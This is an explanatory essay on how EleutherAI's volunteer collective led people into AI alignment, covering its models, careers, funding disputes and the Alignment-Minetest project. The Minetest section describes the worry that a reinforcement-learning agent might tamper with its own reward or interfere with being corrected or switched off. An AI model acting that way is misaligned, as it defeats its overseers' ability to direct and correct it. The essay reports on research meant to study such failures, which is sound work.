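# EleutherAI and other volunteer research collectives as a way into AI alignment

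## How did volunteers come to do research at EleutherAI?

EleutherAI is a non-profit AI research institute that began in July 2020 as a chat server for hobbyists. In its early years it was an open research collective, a group made up mostly of volunteers who did research online and let outsiders watch and join. Its members set out to build a free copy of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had developed but had not made freely available. Some of them then turned to AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, especially as the systems grow more capable. Many had joined with no training in machine learning research. Most of what is known about how they learned it comes from the participants themselves, whose accounts may be biased in EleutherAI's favor.

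### GPT-3 and the first server

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a neural network with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns), only to predict what comes next in a text. The model could also translate, summarise and write stories, though nobody had built in those abilities. It was about a hundred times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, but almost identical in design, so much of the improvement seemed to come from size.

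In June 2020 OpenAI (2020) opened its new models to outside users, but only through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns a completion. It did not release the models' parameters. OpenAI said that sales would help pay for its research, that few others could afford to run such a large model, and that it could cut off an abusive customer but could not recall a published model. Access began as a private beta. A separate programme for academics admitted "a very limited number of researchers" and had tens of thousands of applicants by September.

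Many kinds of research, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output, require the model itself rather than just an API. Connor Leahy, a machine learning researcher and one of EleutherAI's founders, said in a June 2021 podcast interview (The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*) that the behaviour he wanted to study for its security risks barely showed up in smaller models, and that academics with little money could not train a large one. In a 2022 interview (the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*), he argued that training a large model is very expensive but experiments on a finished one cost orders of magnitude less, so a single group could pay for the training once on behalf of everybody else.

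The attempt started as a joke on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers where anyone can open a "server", a community space with separate channels for separate topics. Leahy was passing the pandemic on Shawn Presser's server when he saw a paper that made very large models look almost trainable. He jokingly suggested that they try it, and another member answered "this but unironically". Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao soon founded their own server, first called LibreAI and then EleutherAI, from the Greek word for liberty. EleutherAI (2021) admitted in a retrospective on its first year that nobody had expected to get very far.

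The main obstacle was compute, the processor time needed to train or study AI models. Leahy still had access, from earlier work on GPT-2, to Google's TPU Research Cloud, a programme that lends the company's AI chips to researchers. Those chips were enough for the first models but not for one the size of GPT-3. In December 2020 the cloud company CoreWeave, which wanted to get into large-scale training, offered graphics processors. In return, the volunteers would test its hardware, thank it publicly and publish the resulting model, and neither side would pay the other.

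EleutherAI's first big release was the Pile, a dataset of about 800 gigabytes of mostly English text with a heavy share of scientific and technical documents. The volunteers assembled it because OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training text, and they released the paper describing it on New Year's Day 2021. Two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, followed in March. GPT-J, with 6 billion, came in June, and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022. GPT-NeoX-20B was for a time the largest English language model that anyone could download, though it was about a ninth of the size of GPT-3. By the end of 2022, other groups had published models that matched GPT-3.

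### How a project ran

EleutherAI had no formal membership. People opened the server, started reading, and were members if they considered themselves members. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper by five participants about doing research in public, describes two main kinds of channel. Some were for general discussion, from small talk to technical argument, and others were for running particular projects. The rule was "public by default", meaning that research discussion took place in channels anyone could read unless there was a reason for privacy. Only a few channels, for administration and moderation, were closed.

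A project usually began in response to something like a new paper, an announced result or a question left over from earlier work. One member ran a small experiment alone. If the result looked promising and others took an interest, that member recruited helpers from the server. Once the group had a fairly definite plan, it could ask for a share of the donated compute, and it might get its own channel. People dropped into the channel to see how the work was going, and some stayed to fix a bug or lend expertise. When the paper, model or dataset was ready, the group announced it to the whole server.

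In the protein group, two members, Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide, began to reproduce AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, in January 2021. Their channel attracted biologists and chemists as well as programmers. By June the group had grown large enough to move to a separate server and had several side projects under way, but it had not finished the original replication.

EleutherAI let outsiders watch even its most expensive work. When it started training GPT-NeoX-20B in 2021, it left the web page that charted the run's progress open to the public and told nobody, to see who would notice. The first to notice was an anonymous user of the forum 4chan, according to EleutherAI's second retrospective, which covers July 2021 to the end of 2022. EleutherAI also recounts there that the team had not set aside enough storage for the saved copies of the model and had to move files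 by hand. They forgot more than once, and the run crashed.

Phang and colleagues compare all this to open-source software, where many strangers inspect the same code and catch one another's mistakes. But working in the open also means that anyone can take an idea from a public channel and publish it first, without credit, and a company with more processors may well be faster. Phang and colleagues call this an acceptable sacrifice, though it is probably a larger one for a beginner with a single good idea than for a researcher with many papers.

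### Where newcomers found a place

Members coordinated almost entirely in writing, so newcomers could start by reading months of searchable discussion. They could follow a project from the first suggestion through the failed runs to the result, and pick up the group's habits without taking up anyone's time. Many people only read, or joined the discussion without ever working on a project.

Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate, was one of the silent readers at first. In the 2021 retrospective, he recalled staying because it "cannot hurt to stick around". Five months later, he had helped with the early development of GPT-NeoX, written papers and taken over maintaining a website.

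Others got involved by doing necessary chores. Laurence Golding, a web developer, joined out of boredom after seeing a Reddit post and spent the next month scraping and processing data. He wrote that this taught him how much tedious work goes into a finished paper. His name is on the papers for both the Pile and GPT-NeoX-20B. Janko Prester, a front-end engineer, had expected only a pleasant place to talk about AI. He found that machine learning engineers needed JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, but hated writing it, so this became his "entry ticket" to the projects. Chinese-speaking collaborators contributed in a different way. They came across a Chinese blog post about a better way to encode the position of words in a text and suggested translating it for a Western audience.

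These people could join without a research question. They contributed a skill that the projects lacked, or just their time, and learned to do the research by working on them.

Mohammad Aflah Khan, a computer science undergraduate in Delhi, is a later and better-documented case. In a 2023 interview with EleutherAI, he said he had been using Pythia, a family of language models that EleutherAI built for studying how models change during training. On the project's public code page, he found a request for help with measuring the models' social biases. Working on this was his first contribution, and he went on to other projects. Khan lists himself as one of thirteen authors on the Pythia paper, which appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2023, and he is now listed on EleutherAI's *Staff* page. He already had relevant experience when he volunteered, having worked on hate speech and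 bias in a university laboratory and contributed to several open-source projects.

Some people came to lead projects by taking over work that others had left unfinished. Early in 2022, three members developed the "tuned lens", a technique for reading a language model's provisional predictions partway through its computation. The work stalled when one of them started a company and the others were busy. Nora Belrose, who had heard about EleutherAI's interpretability research from a friend, took on finishing it. Her work grew into a collection of projects, for which she used EleutherAI's compute and worked with its volunteers.

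Phang and colleagues write that people with minimal computer science and no research background became core contributors (volunteers who carry a large share of a project's work or lead it) or research leads "within a matter of weeks". They present this as an anecdote, name nobody, and do not count the people who managed it or the people who tried. The accounts in the 2021 retrospective have a related weakness, because EleutherAI gathered them for an anniversary post from people who were still involved and enthusiastic. Horace He, an AI researcher who wrote one of them, mentioned the many who "come in and offer to help" but described only those who stayed. These accounts show that the route existed, but not how likely a novice was to succeed.

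The skills a volunteer could learn there were mostly practical. Training a large model meant dealing with poorly documented software, splitting the work across many processors and finding out why a run had failed overnight. Volunteers could also learn how much a model's score can depend on the scoring method, which a reader who knows only the published scores would have no reason to suspect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, the recommended method checks how much probability a model gives to the letter of the right answer. When EleutherAI's members scored the full text of the answers instead, performance rose by about as much as they would have expected from replacing a model with 6.7 billion parameters with one that had 175 billion.

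Volunteers also saw more failures than journal readers do. Phang and colleagues say the joking tone on Discord made researchers more willing to share half-supported guesses and negative results. Seeing these may be the most useful part of the server for someone learning to judge which experiments are worth running.

Nobody was assigned to mentor newcomers or required to read their work. Members were by most accounts generous with their knowledge, but a question in a busy channel got an answer only if somebody felt like answering it. Volunteers were also unpaid, which became a serious problem once their new skills could earn them a salary elsewhere. In *Building the Global Research Community*, a page about its present work, EleutherAI accepts that researchers need "compute, mentorship, and the chance to lead" as well as open models and code. On its server, it now asks people who want to learn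 about AI research mainly to observe.

### How alignment came in

EleutherAI has given two slightly different accounts of how much alignment mattered at the start. In the 2021 retrospective, it called safety research "always a primary motivation". In a May 2023 post on the history of its alignment work, it wrote that many core members had thought the subject important but that it "was not the primary focus". Both can be true if the first describes why the founders wanted a large model and the second describes how people spent their evenings, which went largely to data and code. Alignment had its own channel and often came up in the others.

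Outsiders repeatedly raised concerns about the project because building a large language model is also capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful whether or not it makes them safer. EleutherAI answered in a blog post that some important safety research requires access to large models. It argued that GPT-3 had existed for some time without catastrophe, and that OpenAI had already done nearly all the damage by publishing a paper that showed how simple the method was. EleutherAI also said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, since nobody could know what such a system might do. Because of this dispute, anyone who came to help build the model soon ran into a debate about whether to build it at all. The post ended by inviting readers with doubts to argue in the alignment channel.

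Shivanshu Purohit came to EleutherAI out of curiosity. He was annoyed that he had no access to GPT-3 and amazed that people on a chat server meant to copy it. In the 2021 retrospective, he wrote that he had begun to focus on AI safety for the first time in his life because of the general interest in alignment around him.

As the server grew, the single alignment channel became a set of channels on different parts of the problem. Members published some of their ideas on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Several won prizes or honourable mentions in a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when training does not reward it for doing so.

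The reading groups were the closest thing to a course. One was for newer members and used a modified version of AI safety researcher Richard Ngo's curriculum for AGI Safety Fundamentals, a Cambridge programme. The curriculum gave people who had arrived through data scraping or web design an ordered introduction to the arguments, which they could not get from chat messages. The other group covered interpretability. Its members looked for new papers and invited the authors to present them. EleutherAI called the reading groups probably the most notable success of that period in its second retrospective.

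Interpretability also suited what the volunteers already knew. In the May 2023 post, EleutherAI judged it especially easy for working machine learning researchers to take up. Volunteers on the server also had access to large open models to examine and to people who had trained them.

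## Who moved into alignment through EleutherAI, and did the field gain?

By mid-2022, many of the people who had led EleutherAI's big projects had left for paid jobs. Some went to work on alignment, while others joined companies that wanted the same skills for building better models. Both groups had learned those skills on the same projects, so it is hard to credit EleutherAI with the alignment researchers without also counting the people who left to build better models.

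### Where people went

While he ran EleutherAI, Connor Leahy had a day job at the German AI company Aleph Alpha, according to Jim Rutt's introduction of him on The Jim Rutt Show. Leahy described what happened next in a 2022 interview with Michaël Trazzi on the podcast The Inside View. In the autumn of 2021 Nat Friedman, then chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub, offered EleutherAI his help. Friedman donated money, met Leahy in Germany and asked whether he had ever thought of starting a company. Leahy had, but had put the idea aside to concentrate on open-source work. By now he was frustrated with how little research the volunteers finished, so he went to the San Francisco Bay Area to talk to Friedman's friends and possible funders of alignment research.

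Leahy founded Conjecture, a for-profit alignment company in London, with Sid Black, another of EleutherAI's founders, and Gabriel Alfour. It started with three founders and five employees in a cramped shared office, launched in March 2022, and raised about $10 million that year. It had 18 full-time staff by the time EleutherAI wrote its second retrospective.

Alfour, by contrast, was already worried about AI when he joined EleutherAI. He had designed a programming language and founded a cryptocurrency consultancy in France before he tried GPT-3 and began to worry about where such systems might lead. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he then studied AI and joined EleutherAI, where he met Leahy, his future co-founder.

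Conjecture started with interpretability but switched in late 2022 to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems that reason in humanlike ways. Many of its interpretability researchers later left, and its leaders acknowledged in 2023 that their research output had been weak. Leahy ran the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, an advocacy non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. His is probably the best-known career to come out of EleutherAI, where he built open models.

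Leo Gao, the third founder, joined OpenAI to continue his existing alignment research agenda and kept taking part in alignment discussions on the server. Ben Wang, the main builder of GPT-J, also joined OpenAI, but to research language models.

The people who had built image generators mostly went to Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, had been active on EleutherAI's server and recruited there. He later said that EleutherAI "basically split into two", with the capabilities people going to Stability and the alignment people to Conjecture. This is a little too simple, because it leaves out OpenAI and CarperAI, which Louis Castricato set out to build in the spring of 2022 after a research project at EleutherAI. CarperAI makes free tools for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.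 Within about eight months it had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers. Its work is hard to place on either side of Mostaque's split, because the method helps a model do what its users want, which is an alignment goal, but also makes the model a much better product.

Others built their careers inside EleutherAI. Nora Belrose, who had rescued the tuned lens project, was its head of interpretability by late 2023. EleutherAI credits Shivanshu Purohit and Hailey Schoelkopf with the hard work of finishing the Pythia models. Schoelkopf joined after two EleutherAI members met her in 2022 through BigScience, a separate research workshop, so her case is weak evidence that the server itself turned novices into researchers.

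### Four out of five

Leahy told Trazzi that four of the five core people at EleutherAI who had changed jobs as a direct result of it had gone into alignment, but he did not name them. Three are probably Leahy, Black and Gao, since EleutherAI wrote in May 2023 that all its previous founders had left to do full-time alignment research at Conjecture and OpenAI. The fourth is harder to identify. Wang may well be the one who did not go into alignment.

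With so few people, the result depends heavily on who counts as core. Castricato started a company as a result of his work at EleutherAI, and the leading image modellers were at least as central to their projects as Wang was to his. If Leahy's five left out two such people and neither counts as an alignment researcher, the result falls from four out of five to four out of seven.

Leahy also counted only people who had changed jobs, so his figure excludes any volunteer who led a project for a year and then went back to web development. Trazzi left out this restriction when he repeated the claim in a later comment, where he wrote of "four of the five core people of EleutherAI" changing career to work on alignment. His wording implies that EleutherAI had only five core people and that nearly all of them moved into alignment, whereas Leahy's is compatible with a much larger core, most of whom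 did not change jobs.

Nobody knows what the four would have done without EleutherAI, but there is reason to think some would have ended up in alignment anyway. In 2019, a year before the EleutherAI server existed, Leahy was a student who had made a partial copy of GPT-2 and planned to release it. People from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on alignment, persuaded him not to.

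EleutherAI may have changed what its founders could do more than what they cared about. Leahy said most of his knowledge, and his advantage over other researchers, came from building large models and "actually staring at them really hard". He could not have learned this from papers or OpenAI's API. In 2020, an alignment researcher had almost nowhere to practise training a model like GPT-3 without a job at one of a few companies.

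People who joined the server for other reasons are better evidence that it changed minds. Purohit, for example, first took an interest in safety there. Leahy also said he knew several professors who came because they were interested in scaling (improving models by making them larger) and left thinking that alignment might be important. He did not name them, but his explanation is plausible. Machine learning researchers respected EleutherAI's members because they had trained large models themselves, and these members treated alignment as a serious technical subject and "not some weird thing some people in Berkeley think about". Engineers might listen to an argument from someone who had helped debug their code, even if they would have dismissed it from a philosopher.

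### What the models did in other hands

All this recruitment took place around capabilities research, and anyone could use the results. An episode from July 2021 shows how quickly that could happen. OpenAI had published a set of image generators. According to EleutherAI, it did so only because they could not draw anything outside the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Six days later Katherine Crowson, a hobbyist and EleutherAI member, worked out how to steer them with CLIP, another OpenAI model, which scores how well a picture matches a text. OpenAI had judged the generators' risk by what they could do alone, but with CLIP they could illustrate a written description, and people could run the combination in a free online notebook.

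Companies benefited as well. Leading AI laboratories trained models on the Pile, according to Trazzi. CoreWeave, which had lent EleutherAI its processors, helped launch a paid service offering GPT-NeoX-20B a week before the volunteers released the model.

The rule that discussion should be public by default created a further risk, because strangers could read a dangerous idea in an open channel before anybody recognised the danger. Leahy took this risk seriously enough to run Conjecture on the opposite rule, keeping research secret by default. He thought it likely that someone trying to make a network safer or easier to interpret would one day stumble on a simple trick that made it, say, five times more efficient. He compared the secrecy to wearing a seat belt. He denied that he had changed his mind, since EleutherAI under him had always decided case by case what to release, but he conceded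 much of the objection by saying that Conjecture had security measures that "wouldn't be possible at a volunteer driven open source community".

EleutherAI has since adopted its own test. In the May 2023 post, it said it would pursue a project only if it believed the work would not, on balance, increase existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It promised to apply the test even to projects that look like pure alignment research. This is a sensible check on how the group uses its computing power, but it doesn't cover clever ideas that people share informally in chat channels.

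Leahy's main defence was EleutherAI's original one, that OpenAI's paper had already done the damage, 99% of it by his estimate. He said that people at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind had quickly seen what the paper meant, and that only the alignment community had missed it. This is a good answer to the charge that EleutherAI spread the idea of scaling, but a weaker defence of the Pile, which saved other groups months of work whether or not they already believed in large models.

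Leahy also argued that safety researchers needed the models. Some people in alignment had told him to make do with GPT-2 and challenged him to name three experiments that required a larger model. He thought this missed the point, because nobody could know what to look for in a large model before spending a lot of time with one. By 2022 he could give examples. David Bau's laboratory had used EleutherAI's GPT-J to study how a language model stores facts and how to edit them, and Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, had worked with the GPT-Neo models. Even two anonymous critics who published a hostile assessment of Conjecture in 2023 agreed that EleutherAI's models had made some valuable safety research possible.

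Releasing a model did not guarantee that safety researchers would use it. The volunteers had saved copies of GPT-NeoX-20B from different stages of its training, although saving them crashed some runs, and promised them to anyone who asked. When EleutherAI wrote its second retrospective, nobody had made a serious request. Pythia, which EleutherAI built for studying how models change during training, drew more interest. Within a week of its release in December 2022, two papers had cited it and a dozen people had written in about it. The safety benefit seems to have depended on building models for safety research, which EleutherAI did mainly after its race to copy GPT-3 was over.

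Leahy's third answer was that EleutherAI withheld some of its work. He said it had made at least two advances in capabilities before anyone else and told nobody. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and which EleutherAI published later. He did not identify the other. If he is right, a volunteer group can keep a secret when the few people who know it see at once that it matters. Outsiders can't tell how often someone failed to see that a discovery mattered.

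He was less certain about GPT-J. He did not believe releasing it was a mistake, but he considered the opposite view reasonable.

Trazzi defended the founders on different grounds. He wrote that they could not have known a joke on a chat server would attract thousands of people, and that once it had, they could hardly delete the server or tell volunteers who had worked for months that nobody would publish the result. Another commenter replied that this was a good description of how catastrophic risks come about. Both have a point. The founders' position was sympathetic, but a group that expects to be unable to stop later has a strong reason to settle its release policy before recruiting anyone.

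### What funders thought

At least one funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, turned down an application that Leahy made on EleutherAI's behalf. The fund makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's long-term future, including those from AI. Oliver Habryka, who was involved in the fund and runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in an April 2023 email that the fund refused because EleutherAI "mostly seemed like capabilities-research". He said the fund told Leahy it would be interested in paying some of the same people to do alignment research. Habryka later published the email in the dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. He was complaining about how Leahy had afterwards explained the refusal to others, so this is one side of a dispute.

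Stella Biderman, who had taken over from Leahy as head of EleutherAI, responded to the story by describing a better experience. Open Philanthropy, a much larger grant-maker, had recommended $2.6 million over three years for EleutherAI's interpretability research, and she and Belrose had found the process easy. She did not dispute the earlier refusal. The two decisions are reasonably consistent, since the fund had offered to support the people if they worked on alignment, and by the time of the larger grant EleutherAI was asking for money to do interpretability.

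Biderman listed a paper on sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, among the work that had impressed Open Philanthropy. Another commenter was surprised that she claimed it, because they had thought it came mostly from people at Apollo Research, another safety organisation. Biderman explained that one of the researchers had opened a thread in EleutherAI's channel for community projects in June 2023, that the work had moved there, and that three of the five authors had chosen to list EleutherAI as an affiliation. By then, more than half a dozen people were working on follow-up papers. This is a real gain for alignment, but it is hard to say how much of it is due to EleutherAI, since the researchers might have found one another on another server.

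### Trazzi's estimate

Trazzi nevertheless tried to quantify EleutherAI's effects on alignment. He used a scale on which the harm done by publishing the GPT-3 paper was −1, and for each of eight effects he guessed a range that he thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value.

| Effect | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Making machine learning researchers more interested in scaling | −0.1 | −0.025 |
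| Possible harm from later open models built with the same infrastructure | −1 | −0.1 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Making machine learning researchers more interested in alignment | 0.2 | 1 |
| Four of five core people moving into alignment | 0.25 | 1 |
| Making alignment researchers more interested in work on current kinds of AI system | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Creating a space where the two groups could talk and alignment had high status | 0.35 | 0.8 |
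| **Sum of the ends** | **−1** | **3.275** |

He estimated an 80% chance that the total effect was between −1 and 3.275, though he admitted that probability does not work this way, and concluded that EleutherAI was "plausibly net good".

Adding the ends gives an 80% range only if all eight effects rise and fall together. If the effects are independent, a bad result on one will usually come with a better result on another. If they are independent and each has a 10% chance of falling below its range, the chance that all eight do so at once is one in a hundred million.

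For independent quantities that roughly follow a bell curve, the midpoints of the ranges add up, but the half-widths combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Trazzi's midpoints add up to about 1.14, and his half-widths combine to 0.84 (the square root of 0.708), so the 80% range for the total would run from about 0.3 to 2.0. Since this range is entirely above zero, Trazzi's guesses would support a more favourable verdict than the one he drew.

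But the effects are not independent. Machine learning researchers became interested in alignment largely because EleutherAI gave them a place to hear about it, so the fifth and eighth rows of the table partly overlap. Without the eighth row, the same calculation gives a range from about −0.25 to 1.4, which includes zero. All four positive rows also depend on Trazzi's assumption about how much it helps to have more people interested in alignment. If that assumption is too optimistic, all four are too high, and the true range is wider than the calculated one.

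Trazzi also made no deduction for people who learned to train models at EleutherAI and took that skill to Stability AI or to language model research at OpenAI, though he gave EleutherAI credit for those who moved into alignment. Without the eighth row, the midpoints add up to 0.56. Anyone who thinks those careers did a little more than half as much harm as the GPT-3 paper would get a central estimate below zero.

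## Why did volunteer work stall, and what did EleutherAI change?

Within a few months of releasing GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, EleutherAI was so quiet that its members sometimes wondered whether it was over. Unpaid work had already been going wrong for some time, but the big models had partly hidden this because people would give up their evenings for a famous project.

### What volunteers left undone

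Leahy compared running EleutherAI to herding cats, if the cats were also brilliant and had "crippling ADHD". Volunteers wanted to do the interesting parts. Jobs like fixing bugs and scraping data very often went undone, and nobody could insist on them because the volunteers were unpaid. The project was lucky that Laurence Golding spent a month scraping data for the Pile.

Writing up results was another chore. In the spring of 2021, members developed VQGAN-CLIP, a method for making and editing images from a written description. They shared it in a free online notebook, and other people soon built variants. EleutherAI took about a year to write the paper.

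The volunteers did meet a deadline for GPT-NeoX-20B, but only by committing to it in public. They normally refused to give dates. This time they told the whole server that the model would be out in a week, and a widely shared blog post made the date public. EleutherAI describes that week as "a mad dash of writing, benchmarking, and analysis". The blog post also reported that the model did worse than a smaller rival on standard tests, but this was a mistake caused by a bug in the code that joined the model's pieces together. People were still asking about the supposedly poor results at the end of the year.

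Leahy thought the pandemic had made volunteer work easier at first, because people stuck at home had little else to do. By 2022 they had jobs and social lives again, and few wanted to come home and spend two hours on a race condition, a bug that appears only when parts of a program run in an unlucky order. A worldwide shortage of graphics processors had also held up GPT-NeoX for months in 2021.

People seldom announced that they were leaving a project. Phang and colleagues write that members who had been keen at the start would "passively reduce their involvement", deliver their share very late, or never deliver it. This was probably worse for a project than an open resignation, because the others could not tell whether to wait or reassign the task. Phang and colleagues credit EleutherAI's earlier success partly to good luck in its members and its high-profile projects. They thought the group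 would need a way to reward good work to last.

Credit was the main reward a volunteer could expect, and outsiders could take it by publishing ideas from the open channels. Taking a year to write a paper can only have increased this risk. EleutherAI tried to protect its claims by blogging about findings that it never turned into papers and by citing its own tweets. Phang and colleagues' paper, for example, cites a 2021 tweet by Stella Biderman about rotary embeddings, a way of encoding the position of words. Phang and colleagues admit that such measures are not always enough, but they don't identify any idea that someone took, so it is hard to say how often this happened.

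### The lull of 2022

In its second retrospective, EleutherAI calls the months from April to July 2022 its "identity crisis". It attributes this mainly to former leaders having left for paid jobs while the remaining active members worked mostly on projects organised elsewhere. Biderman, for example, was busy with the BigScience workshop. Research on image generators also gradually moved off the server, along with the people Stability AI had hired.

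The decline then led more people to leave. Many had come to the server mainly to watch researchers at work and talk to them, so they had less reason to visit once the research moved. Members "wanted to be where the activity was", so they followed it, and the server became even quieter. The reading groups and alignment discussions continued, but so many alignment researchers had gone to Conjecture and OpenAI that EleutherAI could do little alignment research of its own apart from interpretability.

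Its members kept doing research. When EleutherAI reviewed its work in early 2023, it counted 28 papers, dozens of models and ten codebases from the previous 18 months. Other groups had led some of this work. The only major project EleutherAI led during the lull was the overdue paper on VQGAN-CLIP. Beginners therefore lost more than the list of papers suggests. An experienced member could move to BigScience, but BigScience worked in an invitation-only chat space, where a stranger could not read along.

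EleutherAI's original purpose was also becoming less urgent. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was only in a three-way tie for the sixth-largest language model that anyone could download. EleutherAI describes this as a kind of freedom, since its members could now study large models without training them first. But it probably made volunteering less attractive to people who had joined to build something that no company would give them.

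Biderman eventually concluded, as Leahy had, that EleutherAI was too chaotic and could hardly keep people when it taught them skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asked them to work for free. The better it taught them, the sooner an employer would make an offer. Each departure also removed someone who could have helped the next beginner. The departures didn't hurt the volunteers who got jobs, but they were a serious problem for any project that needed the same people for a year.

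### Bringing the work back, and paying for it

Leahy had responded by starting a company. Biderman had offers from companies that built language models, but she did not think it would be right to stop working on open-source AI. She spent the summer of 2022 planning how to revive EleutherAI as a non-profit institute.

Biderman believed the first task was to get people working on the server again. She opened a public channel for her own project, the Pythia models, and persuaded two established members to run their projects there too. Aran Komatsuzaki's project aimed to improve T5, a Google language model, and Katherine Crowson's studied diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Biderman also helped current and former core contributors find funding so they could treat EleutherAI as a part-time job. Stability AI provided much of the support.

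By the end of the year, nearly a dozen people were working on interpretability papers, and the original channel had become so crowded that EleutherAI set up a new section of the server. The research in the Pythia channel had drawn Nora Belrose to EleutherAI. Biderman had hoped that work done in the open would attract people who could take on more of it, and Belrose is a good example. But the money and the public projects arrived together, so nobody can tell how much either would have achieved alone.

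When EleutherAI announced the institute in early 2023, it said the biggest obstacle to its work was that most contributors could not keep up "cutting-edge AI research on the side" of a forty-hour job. Biderman similarly told the technology site TechCrunch, in a report reposted as LBCI's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit*, that a formal organisation could employ people full time and take on longer projects than volunteers could manage. The backers included Stability AI, the AI company Hugging Face, the design company Canva and Nat Friedman, formerly of GitHub. Shivanshu Purohit told The NonProfit Times that non-profit status had allowed EleutherAI to accept money from Hugging Face and Stability AI.

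Three people would run the institute, with Biderman as executive director and head of research, Purohit as head of engineering, and Curtis Huebner as head of alignment, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*. Purohit had been an early volunteer. Leahy joined the board.

The Decoder also reported that 20 researchers could now work full time for EleutherAI. The announcement said only that more than twenty regular contributors were "now working full-time doing research", not that the institute employed all of them. Even so, this was a large change for a group whose members had recently been fitting research around other jobs.

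Paying salaries dealt with the most obvious problem, because EleutherAI could reasonably expect paid researchers to fix dull bugs during working hours. It also made EleutherAI dependent on its donors, some of which sold AI products. Salaries did not directly help the remaining volunteers, who still had to find time for the work and still had good reason to leave when an employer offered to pay them.

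Volunteers kept their access to the work. EleutherAI says that its server "does not strongly differentiate" between employees, volunteers and collaborators from other institutions. But the first volunteers had built and run everything themselves, and later ones joined an organisation with paid leaders and its own research priorities. This may well be better for beginners, since paid leaders are more likely to stay, but it also leaves less for an untrained newcomer to take charge of.

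EleutherAI still had to consider what volunteers would enjoy. In *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther* (May 2023), Huebner listed what EleutherAI looked for in a new project, starting with enthusiasm from volunteers and partners. This is sensible when people can leave at any time, but people don't always enjoy important work.

### Alignment-Minetest

Huebner was himself leading a project that relied on volunteers, called Alignment-Minetest. It grew out of a worry about reinforcement learning, which trains an AI agent by rewarding it for doing what its designers want. The agent and whatever computes its reward are both part of the environment, though textbooks usually draw the agent and the environment as two separate boxes, with the reward coming from the environment. A capable agent might therefore learn to tamper with the reward, which researchers call wireheading, instead of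 doing the task. It might also interfere with attempts to correct it or switch it off.

The team wanted to study such failures in Minetest, an open-source engine for block-building games similar to Minecraft. Pantyhose-X (2023) reproduced the original outline on GitHub in *For more people to learn about the EleutherAI/minetest project*. The outline listed Huebner as the main contact, along with a deputy and four other interested people. According to the outline, a game could not fully test what happens when the boundary between an agent and its surroundings breaks down, but it could come much closer than the usual experiments.

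The project suited volunteers well in some ways. It needed hardly any compute at first, because Minetest "runs on a potato", and programmers could contribute without knowing much about machine learning. But most of the early work was ordinary software development, the kind of work EleutherAI's volunteers had been leaving undone. The outline allowed two or three months for a first phase, ending in December 2022. By then the team was supposed to have a prototype, a set of possible alignment tests and a plan for the full environment.

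Huebner and four co-authors presented Minetester, the resulting software, in an EleutherAI post on July 8, 2023. They had modified the game to send rewards to an agent and keep its server in step with the agent's view of the world. Researchers could control all this from Python, the programming language most used in machine learning. Similar systems already existed for Minecraft, but Minecraft's code is closed, and one of the layers that connected it to AI agents had not been updated in five years.

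To test the software, the team trained a small neural network to break wood. At first the agent flailed and almost never hit a tree, so it had nothing to learn from. The team then made the task much easier by limiting the agent to a few movements, keeping its digging action permanently on and giving it extra reward for jumping. They could also reward it for having a tree in view or standing near one. With this help the agent learned the task, and even learned to leave the bottom log of a tree in place so that it could climb up and reach the higher ones.

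They then tried to work out how the network did it. It appeared to look for trees and turn towards them. When they showed it the mirror image of a scene, its preference for turning left or right reversed. It also turned the right way at night, when the trees were brighter than their surroundings instead of darker, so it was not merely comparing the brightness of the two sides of the screen. In the second and third layers they found a neuron that responded fairly consistently to trees. But they could not interpret many of the others, and they stopped before they fully understood the network.

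This was a respectable first result, and the team published a notebook so that readers could follow the analysis. The team noted that even this simple network would have been difficult to understand without knowing the game and what the agent had been trained to do, which suggested how hard the original question would be. They had not yet tested whether an agent would tamper with its reward, and studying failures of that kind was still "the long-term goal".

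The post ended with a call for volunteers to help record human players, support several agents at once and move to Gymnasium, a newer standard for connecting agents to environments. The foundation that maintains Gymnasium had already been in touch about working together. On July 16, Trazzi published an interview with Huebner on The Inside View. The podcast directory PodM8 lists the episode as *Curtis Huebner on Doom, AI Timelines and Alignment at EleutherAI*.

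The project seems to have faded soon afterwards. EleutherAI's *Alignment MineTest*, the project's own page, still describes it as in its "early stages", and EleutherAI no longer mentions it among its main areas of work. According to Ecosyste.ms' *minetest-interpretabilty-notebook*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source software, nobody had changed the notebook since the day before the post appeared. This is weaker evidence, since the notebook was only meant to accompany the post. By October 2024 Huebner was writing about how outsiders could check the training data of language models for risks.

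Lack of pay only partly explains why the work stalled. The institute's head of alignment led the project, which deliberately studied something other than language models just as most of the field was turning to them. But it needed months of patient engineering before anyone could run the experiments that had made it interesting.

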